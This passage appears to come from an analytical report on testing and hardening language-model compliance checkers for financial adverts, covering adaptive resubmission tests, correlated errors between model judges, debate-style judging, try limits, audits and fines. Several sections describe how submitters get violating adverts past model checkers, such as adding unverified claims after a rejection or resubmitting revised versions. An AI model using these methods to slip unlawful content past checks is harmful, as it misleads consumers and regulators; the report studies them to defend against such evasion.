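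Feedback makes later tries more likely to succeed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), repeated submission improved models' results on all five benchmarks. On a set of programming tasks, it added 16.0 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 12.7 points when they didn't. These were attempts to answer correctly, though, not to win a false approval.

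The checker may also respond differently to a second try, at least if it can see the first. In the study of refunds and insurance claims, Yao and colleagues took requests that clearly failed the criteria because one piece of evidence was missing, and added an unverified statement that would fill the gap. The models approved these requests 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the statement followed a rejection than when it was included in a fresh request. Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning switched on approved 22.4% of the follow-ups and 3.0% of the fresh requests. But GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model in the study, approved none of the unjustified requests.

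These effects push the success rate in different directions, so a tester has to measure the rate after twelve tries rather than calculate it from the rate after one.

### A test procedure

Qualified people should decide which test cases break the rule before they see the checker's verdicts, because people tend to accept a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to identify themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but many people adopted them, and models scored significantly higher when the researchers used the resulting labels as the correct answers. The participants were online workers doing a subjective task, and compliance lawyers might resist the suggestions better. Still, *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance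 of the Sapporo criteria* rated one medical study at high risk of bias for the same practice, because whoever made the reference diagnosis had used the result of the test under study.

The experts can look at the checker's verdicts after recording their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) followed this order with its annotators, and the model sometimes found examples that people had overlooked. A tester who does this should keep the original labels and record every later change, so that readers can see how much the verdicts influenced the experts.

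The test also needs cases near the legal line. Yao and colleagues used only requests that clearly failed or clearly passed, and two human annotators agreed with the intended answer on all 53 that they checked. Clear cases suit an experiment on one specific effect, but they would make a checker look more accurate than it is. *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein* describes a similar problem in medicine, where studies can overestimate a test's accuracy if they recruit patients and healthy people as separate groups. For the brewery's bond, a tester should include headlines that an explanation might or might not make compliant, as well as adverts with no risk warning. If the experts still disagree about a case after discussion, the tester should report the checker's verdicts on it separately instead of classing the case as compliant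 or non-compliant.

Next, the tester should remove, swap or reverse the rule, as Sadhu and colleagues did, to see whether the checker's verdicts change. This test works best with cases whose correct verdict depends on the rule, and the checker needs the rule's full text.

After that, the tester should bring in people or AI systems that revise violating adverts in response to the checker's verdicts. They should get the same feedback as real submitters and a fixed number of tries per advert, such as twelve. Without a fixed number, one checker could look better than another because the people or systems testing it gave up sooner.

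Experts then label the approved revisions, again without knowing the verdict, because some will have become lawful. The main result is the share of original adverts for which at least one violating version passed within one, three and twelve tries. The tester should also report how the successes were distributed, as Anthropic does by scenario, because one easily exploited gap needs a different fix from a small weakness everywhere. Honest submitters should get the same number of tries with compliant adverts that the checker has rejected, to show how many eventually get approval and how many tries it takes.

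The results should then be broken down by rule. Suppose 90 of 100 violating adverts lack a risk warning and 10 have a misleading headline. A checker that approves 1% of the first kind and 50% of the second has an overall false approval rate of about 6%. An operator who relied on that average would badly underestimate false approvals once submitters learned to include the warning and put the deception in the headline.

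The last step, after launch, is for experts to review a random sample of approved adverts. Complaints can't replace this, because many people don't recognise or report violations. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the true extent of violations. In the example at the start of this section, a review of 1,000 random approvals would find about 5 or 6 violations before submitters adapted and about 32 afterwards. The platform would then see an increase that it couldn't see from its rejection count. The reviews might also deter some submitters.

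To calculate the false approval rate in use, the experts also need a random sample of rejections. Suppose they estimate from the samples that 300 of the 9,325 approved adverts break the rules and that 200 of the 675 rejections were correct. The checker then approved 300 of the 500 violating adverts, a false approval rate of 60%.

Random samples are inefficient when violations are very rare. Pinterest therefore samples suspicious and widely seen content more often, then gives each item less weight the more likely it was to be picked, so the estimate isn't skewed. It counts views instead of posts, because a violating post matters more when more people see it. A language model labels the daily sample for less than a tenth of what human labeling would cost, and people check some of its labels on the same kind of traffic. An operator who copied this for a compliance checker would need to use different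 models to check submissions and to label the sample, since a single model would probably miss the same violations both times.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a checker approves none of 300 violating test cases. That doesn't show that its false approval rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false approvals would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the result supports a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A useful shortcut for any test with no false approvals is:

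upper limit on the false approval rate ≈ 3 / number of violating cases

By this formula, it takes about 3,000 violating cases to support a rate below 0.1%. One false approval among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Yao and colleagues report an upper limit wherever a model approved no cases, which is good practice. If a model approved none of their 130 unjustified requests, the limit would be about 2.3%. The patent checker's 543 detections without a miss would support a limit of about 0.6% if the sentences were independent.

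The test cases probably weren't independent, since many came from the same documents and the same two drafting tools. Testing 300 slightly different versions of ten adverts provides much less evidence than testing 300 unrelated ones. The upper limit on the miss rate also applies only to the kind of case tested. Catching all 300 missing risk warnings doesn't show how often the checker misses misleading headlines. An operator who wants a limit of 1% for each of ten rules therefore needs about 300 violating cases per rule, or 3,000 in all.

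If testers in an adaptive test start with 300 different violating adverts, make twelve tries with each and never get a violating version approved, the 1% limit likewise covers submitters of similar skill who stop after twelve tries. The 3,600 tries don't count as 3,600 cases, because the tries with each advert are related.

Finding enough real violations can be the most expensive part. If 5% of submissions are violations, experts would have to label about 6,000 random submissions to find 300 violations, and if 0.1% are, about 300,000. Testers can save work by writing violating adverts themselves or searching for suspicious ones, but the result then applies only to violations they thought of or knew how to find.

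## What reduces false approvals, and what does it cost honest submitters?

Some safeguards help a checker tell lawful adverts from unlawful ones, while others only make it reject more of both. Audits and fines don't change the checker's verdicts, but they make it less profitable to game them. We can compare these safeguards using the platform from the previous section, where 500 of the 10,000 adverts are unlawful and the checker wrongly approves 50 of those and wrongly rejects 475 lawful ones.

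### Stricter instructions and more training

Rewriting the model's instructions takes little effort, but it hasn't worked well. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it worse at separating good documents from bad ones, and making models copy out the relevant clause didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

In *PENUMBRA*, Rhodes (2026) tried revising the judge's instructions automatically, using a code of conduct written for an AI financial adviser. One model wrote answers that broke the code, another judged them using written checklists, and software amended the checklists when the judge missed a violation. With the amended checklists, the judge caught 3.4 percentage points more of the violations, but its false rejection rate rose from 2.6% to 18.2%. If the rates changed by the same amounts on the platform, it would stop 17 more unlawful adverts and reject about 1,480 more lawful ones, or 87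 for each additional unlawful advert stopped.

The increase in false rejections may be smaller than measured. Before measuring them, Rhodes discarded 22 of 99 supposedly compliant answers because a judge had rejected them under the original checklists. If some of those answers did comply, the original false rejection rate was higher than 2.6%.

Training on evasive examples is more promising, since it raised the scores of small models in *FinRegGuard* and reduced both kinds of error in the study of covert adverts on Rednote. A stricter threshold can't reduce both. But somebody has to collect and label the examples, and the operator has to repeat the work when submitters find new ways to evade the check. The training set also needs lawful adverts that resemble the unlawful ones, or the model may learn to reject anything that looks unusual.

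### A second judge

Suppose the platform adds a second model with the same error rates and approves an advert only if both models do. If their errors were independent, both would approve an unlawful advert 1% of the time (10% of 10%). In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes. If each has an error rate of p, then:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

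| | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 5% |
| Two models, independent errors | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two models, error correlation of 0.56 | 6.0% | 7.1% |

The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

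With a correlation that high, adding a second model is only slightly better than using a stricter threshold with one. On the bell curves used earlier, a single model could match the pair's false approval rate of 6.0% with a false rejection rate of about 8.5%, compared with 7.1% for the pair. The second model would help far more if the errors were independent. The pair's false approval rate would then be 1%, and a single model would have to reject about 27% of lawful adverts to match it.

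A common way to express this loss is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a panel of n:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the three leading models, this comes to 1.4. Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between Google's own models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. If the platform also required a small model's approval, it would reject many more lawful adverts.

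Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one statement follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. The best single model roughly matched the panel on one set of questions and beat it on two others. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges that checked product data for online shops beat every individual judge, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

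In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. When some models marked the others' answers, they overrated weaker models because they shared some of those models' mistakes. The effect was often larger between models from the same company. A brewery that drafts its advert with a model closely related to the checker could benefit from this without trying to cheat.

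None of these studies tested legal compliance, so an operator should measure the correlation between the judges' errors on its own labelled adverts before paying for a second judge. For fixed requirements, the best second judge may be ordinary software. A program that compares the FCA's risk warning with the text on the page will make mistakes, but it is unlikely to make the same ones as a language model.

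### Arguing both sides

An operator can have models argue the case instead of asking for a second verdict. In *CourtGuard*, a system by Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), software retrieves the parts of a policy that seem relevant to a text. One model argues that the text breaks the policy, and another argues that it complies or falls under an exemption. After two rounds, a third model scores regulatory risk and practical risk separately, each from 1 to 3. The text counts as safe if the scores add up to 2 or 3, borderline at 4, and unsafe at 5 or 6.

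This design could help honest submitters. A model assigned to defend the brewery may look for the exception that lets the brewery give away its own beer, which a single judge might overlook.

CourtGuard's measured gains are small. Across eight collections of mostly chatbot answers, it was right 87% of the time on average, compared with 86% for several simpler designs. On a separate set that three people had labelled, it had a false approval rate of 4.3% and a false rejection rate of 10.9%. A model of the same size that OpenAI had trained to follow written policies had a higher false approval rate (9.9%) and a lower false rejection rate (6.9%). The average of the two error rates is nearly the same for both systems (7.6% for CourtGuard and 8.4% for the OpenAI model), so the main difference is that CourtGuard was stricter. On the platform, a difference of this size would stop 28 more unlawful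 adverts and reject 380 more lawful ones. These figures are for a single round of argument, and a second round caught no more violations.

Suleymanov and colleagues also tested the system on 33 privacy and copyright cases, using the text of the GDPR and an EU copyright directive. A legal expert agreed with the system on 31 of them (93.9%). But the expert reviewed the system's verdicts and reasoning instead of deciding each case independently, and people tend to accept a model's suggestions, so the result is better evidence that the reasoning was persuasive than that the verdicts were right.

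The main drawback is time. Two rounds of argument and a judgment take five model calls instead of one. That may be acceptable for a technical file, but it is a lot for a platform with millions of adverts a day.

### Referring doubtful cases to people

An operator could also send doubtful cases to a person, but the judging model's stated confidence doesn't seem to identify those cases reliably. Rhodes had a model write answers that complied with one of eleven rules. Some complied plainly, some used cautious and heavily qualified language, and others came as close to breaking the rule as possible. A judge's average stated confidence was 0.935 for the clear answers, 0.929 for the cautious ones and 0.928 for the borderline ones.

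Disagreement between two judges from different companies was more informative. They disagreed on 0% of the clear answers, 3.2% of the cautious ones and 9.1% of the borderline ones. Only 77 answers remained after screening, and the percentages imply that the judges disagreed on none of 24, one of 31 and two of 22. Three disagreements are too few to establish how strong the pattern is. Even if the rates are accurate, a system that referred only disagreements to a person would have referred only two of the 22 borderline answers.

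Rhodes then used disagreement between the judges to search for the line between compliance and violation. Software made small edits to an answer until the judges' combined verdict changed, then kept the versions before and after the change. This produced 144 pairs of nearly identical texts, covering 47 of the 60 rules tested. The two versions in a pair differed by a median of 14 words. In 78 pairs, both judges approved one version and rejected the other. In the remaining 66, they disagreed about at least one version.

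In one pair, an adviser tells a client about the risks of investing in a semiconductor company. One version mentions "customer concentration issues", and the other omits those words. The adviser had already retrieved data showing that the company depended on a few customers, so the shorter version breaks the rule against selectively omitting material information, but nobody could tell without seeing that data.

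No person has checked whether the judges separated compliant from violating versions correctly. Both judges in the search came from the same company, and a third model rejected 41% of the versions that they had both approved in the 78 clear pairs. Some of the disagreements between the judges came from the checklists. When Rhodes removed the checklists from the 66 disputed pairs, the judges agreed on 35, although many of those disagreements would have disappeared on a second try even with the checklists. An operator could use such pairs to find rules that need clearer instructions, but should be wary of training a checker on them. The violating version was longer in 76% of the clear pairs, so the checker might only learn to reject long answers.

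When the models disagree about an advert, referring it to reviewers is better for honest submitters than automatically rejecting it. With the two correlated models described above, the platform would refer about 440 of its 10,000 adverts. If the reviewers were always right, wrongly approved adverts would fall from 50 to 30 and wrongly rejected ones from 475 to about 280. The reviewers would not see the remaining 30 violations, because both models would approve them.

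Reviewers also make more mistakes when they have too much to do. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. If an operator refers more cases without hiring more reviewers, the reviewers may therefore wrongly approve some of the cases that the checker would have wrongly approved.

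### Limits on tries

If an unlawful advert has an independent 5% chance of approval on each try, limiting a submitter to three tries instead of twelve cuts the chance of at least one approval from 46% to 14%. The limit has to apply to a verified person or company, because a submitter could otherwise get more tries by opening another account.

A limit of three tries does little harm to honest submitters if the checker's mistakes are random, because a lawful advert will probably pass on the second try. But a checker that makes the same mistake every time, such as objecting to the word "guaranteed" in "No return is guaranteed", will reject a lawful advert on all three tries. Submitters therefore need a way to appeal to a person, which takes some of the reviewers' time.

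Submitters also adapt to the limit. Naito argues that any published measure "invites optimization against it". If an institution limits the number of submissions, people make each one longer or more complex, and if it limits length, they make the text denser. There is some evidence of this from patents. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where patent offices charge for claims but not effectively for length, descriptions have grown longer for two decades. A business limited to three submissions a month might combine several products in one advert, giving the checker more to examine and more chances to miss something.

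Naito suggests scoring several countable features together, such as length and the number of claims and references, so that reducing one tends to increase another. Such a score is harder to get around, but language models help submitters do that too, and Naito expects it to become less effective over time. In simulations based on assumed growth rates, the combined system usually did no better than adding reviewers alone if the score stopped working within about six years.

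Another option, which Naito considers, is to make a verified person sit through a waiting period for every submission above the limit. This would discourage people who send thousands of low-value submissions, but it would do much less against a submitter who expects to gain 10,000 from a single approval. If the verified person's time is worth 30 an hour and the submission is complex enough to double the wait, the basic waiting period would have to exceed 166 hours to outweigh that gain. Waiting would also be a particular burden for people with disabilities or in remote areas, and Naito doesn't recommend it in this form.

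### Rules that people respond to

Computer scientists study this kind of problem as "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic model, a game with two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change what Jury sees, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will accept any cost below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and selects pupils by the number of books in their homes. Parents can then buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances.

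When submitters can alter their work to score higher, the best response is often to raise the pass mark in anticipation. Suppose a checker scores adverts from 0 to 100 for how well they explain the risks and approves those that score at least 60. If padding can easily add up to 10 points, a poor advert that deserves 55 will pass. Raising the pass mark to 70 stops it, but a good advert that deserves 65 then fails too, unless its author adds padding.

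Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable under broad assumptions about the effort it takes to change a submission. If an institution adopts a rule that is more accurate under gaming than its original one, people who deserve approval need more effort to get it. The burden can fall most heavily on groups that already find the standard harder to meet, which for financial adverts might mean small businesses without a compliance department.

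The basic model is also a poor guide to compliance because it scores Jury's decision against what Contestant was like before making any changes. If the brewery corrected its advert and the checker approved it, the model would count the approval as a mistake. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) argues that some of the effort people make to pass is real improvement rather than gaming, and examines when a rule can encourage such improvement.

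Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. Gaming changes the decision but not the quality the decision is supposed to measure, while improvement changes both. For instance, an employer might favour programmers who contribute to free software projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who start contributing to get hired will improve, but if good programmers merely happen to contribute more, these applicants may not improve. They proved that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as working out these causes.

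An operator can publish a test in full when the only way to pass it is to comply with the law. For example, an advert without the FCA's warning breaks the rule, and adding the warning in the required form fixes that violation. Deleting the word "secure" from an advert, by contrast, may only disguise a violation, so a checker that approves the advert because the word is gone encourages submitters to game the check.

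### Secret checkers and vague rejections

The operator can keep the checker's instructions, threshold and model name secret, even though the law itself has to be public. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the decisions. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected people's credit records to work out how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

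Secrecy can even make decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied applicants who have to guess a secret rule from other people's results:

price of opacity = error rate when applicants respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the real rule

People tend to make only the changes they think they need, so if they guess a secret rule slightly wrong, many stop just short of the real line. An institution that raised its bar because it expected everyone to respond correctly will then reject qualified people it would have accepted under a public rule. Secrecy isn't always harmful, because wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the institution's own mistakes. But in experiments with data on loan requests, it did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. Similarly, an agency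 that submits adverts for hundreds of clients would learn more about a secret checker than the brewery could.

Vague rejections also hurt honest submitters. Suppose the brewery's marketing manager has copied the short version of the risk warning, and the checker replies only that the advert breaks the rules. The manager can't tell whether the problem is the warning, the headline or the free beer. The brewery might use up its remaining tries or remove a lawful offer that wasn't the problem. A submitter testing many versions can learn from which ones pass, so a vague reply may hinder that submitter less than the brewery.

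A reasonable compromise would be to vary the explanation with the kind of requirement. For a fixed requirement, such as the warning, the operator can explain exactly what is wrong. For a standard, it can name the provision and describe the false impression, such as that savers might think they can't lose money, without revealing the score or which words lowered it. This gives an honest business enough to act on. A dishonest business also learns which impression to hide better, so the operator should test how many violations get through with each kind of explanation. Online platforms in the EU have less freedom to withhold details, since the Digital Services Act requires them to give reasons when they remove content.

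### Evidence that the submitter can't invent

None of these measures helps much with a plausible false claim, because the checker can't detect that it is false. The operator has to get evidence from somewhere else, such as a land registry or the surveyor who valued the brewery's buildings. This makes lying harder, but honest businesses have to pay for the valuation and wait for the answer.

Checking only some claims costs less and can still change behaviour. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who falls just short of approval. The applicant can earn a real qualification at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves them 2 worse off than being approved. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, lying has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If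 it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the qualification instead.

The threat of detection leads applicants to improve only if they can meet the requirement honestly. Otherwise they give up, which still protects the lender. A higher risk of detection would encourage the brewery to get a real valuation if its buildings are worth enough, and to drop the claim if they aren't.

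### Audits and fines

The same reasoning applies to adverts that the checker has already approved. The operator or a regulator can pick some of them at random, have experts examine them, and fine submitters who broke the rules. Suppose that approval of an unlawful advert is worth 50 to the submitter, the fine is 500, and each try costs 1. Before subtracting that cost:

value of a try = chance of approval × (50 − chance of being caught × 500)

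| Chance of approval per try | Share of violations caught later | Value of a try | Profit after the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | −1.00 |

Halving the false approval rate reduces the profit but doesn't remove it, so a patient submitter keeps trying. If tries are independent, the submitter needs about ten at the original rate and spends 10 to gain 25 after the expected fine. At the lower rate, it needs about 20 tries and spends 20 for the same gain, which still leaves a profit of 5. Catching 10% of violations works better because an approval is then worth nothing after the expected fine, however many tries the submitter makes. In this example, catching a little over 8% would be enough, since each try also costs money.

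The example assumes that the submitter knows the risk and that somebody can collect the fine. A scammer who uses a false identity and disappears after a week may never pay, so for such submitters the operator would need to verify identities or take a deposit before publication. The audits also have to find violations that the checker missed, and auditors who see only the finished page will have as much trouble detecting a false valuation as the checker did.

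Choosing adverts to audit at random is a sensible starting point. According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), the best audit policy is simple when everyone who meets a threshold can be approved, but much harder to find when applicants compete for a limited number of places. A platform doesn't limit how many adverts it can approve, so the simpler case applies.

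Audits also penalize some honest submitters, because auditors make mistakes too. Suppose the platform audits 10% of its 9,075 approved adverts, and the auditors wrongly find a violation in 1% of the lawful ones they check. About nine honest businesses would have to pay 500 each. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that an institution should audit only as much as needed to deter gaming, because further audits mainly produce more false accusations.

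The institution and the public may want different kinds of deterrence. Auditing 1% of adverts with a fine of 5,000 would deter a submitter who cares only about average profit just as well as auditing 10% with a fine of 500, and would take far less of the platform's expert time. But a wrongly accused brewery would owe 5,000, which could put a small business in serious trouble. An institution that doesn't bear this harm will prefer large fines and few audits, while one that takes it into account will prefer smaller fines and more audits.

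The platform could further protect honest businesses by fining only those that gamed the check and asking the others to correct or withdraw their adverts. If it kept every rejected version and the reason for rejecting it, it could tell which businesses had acted on the reason and which had only looked for another way to give the same impression.
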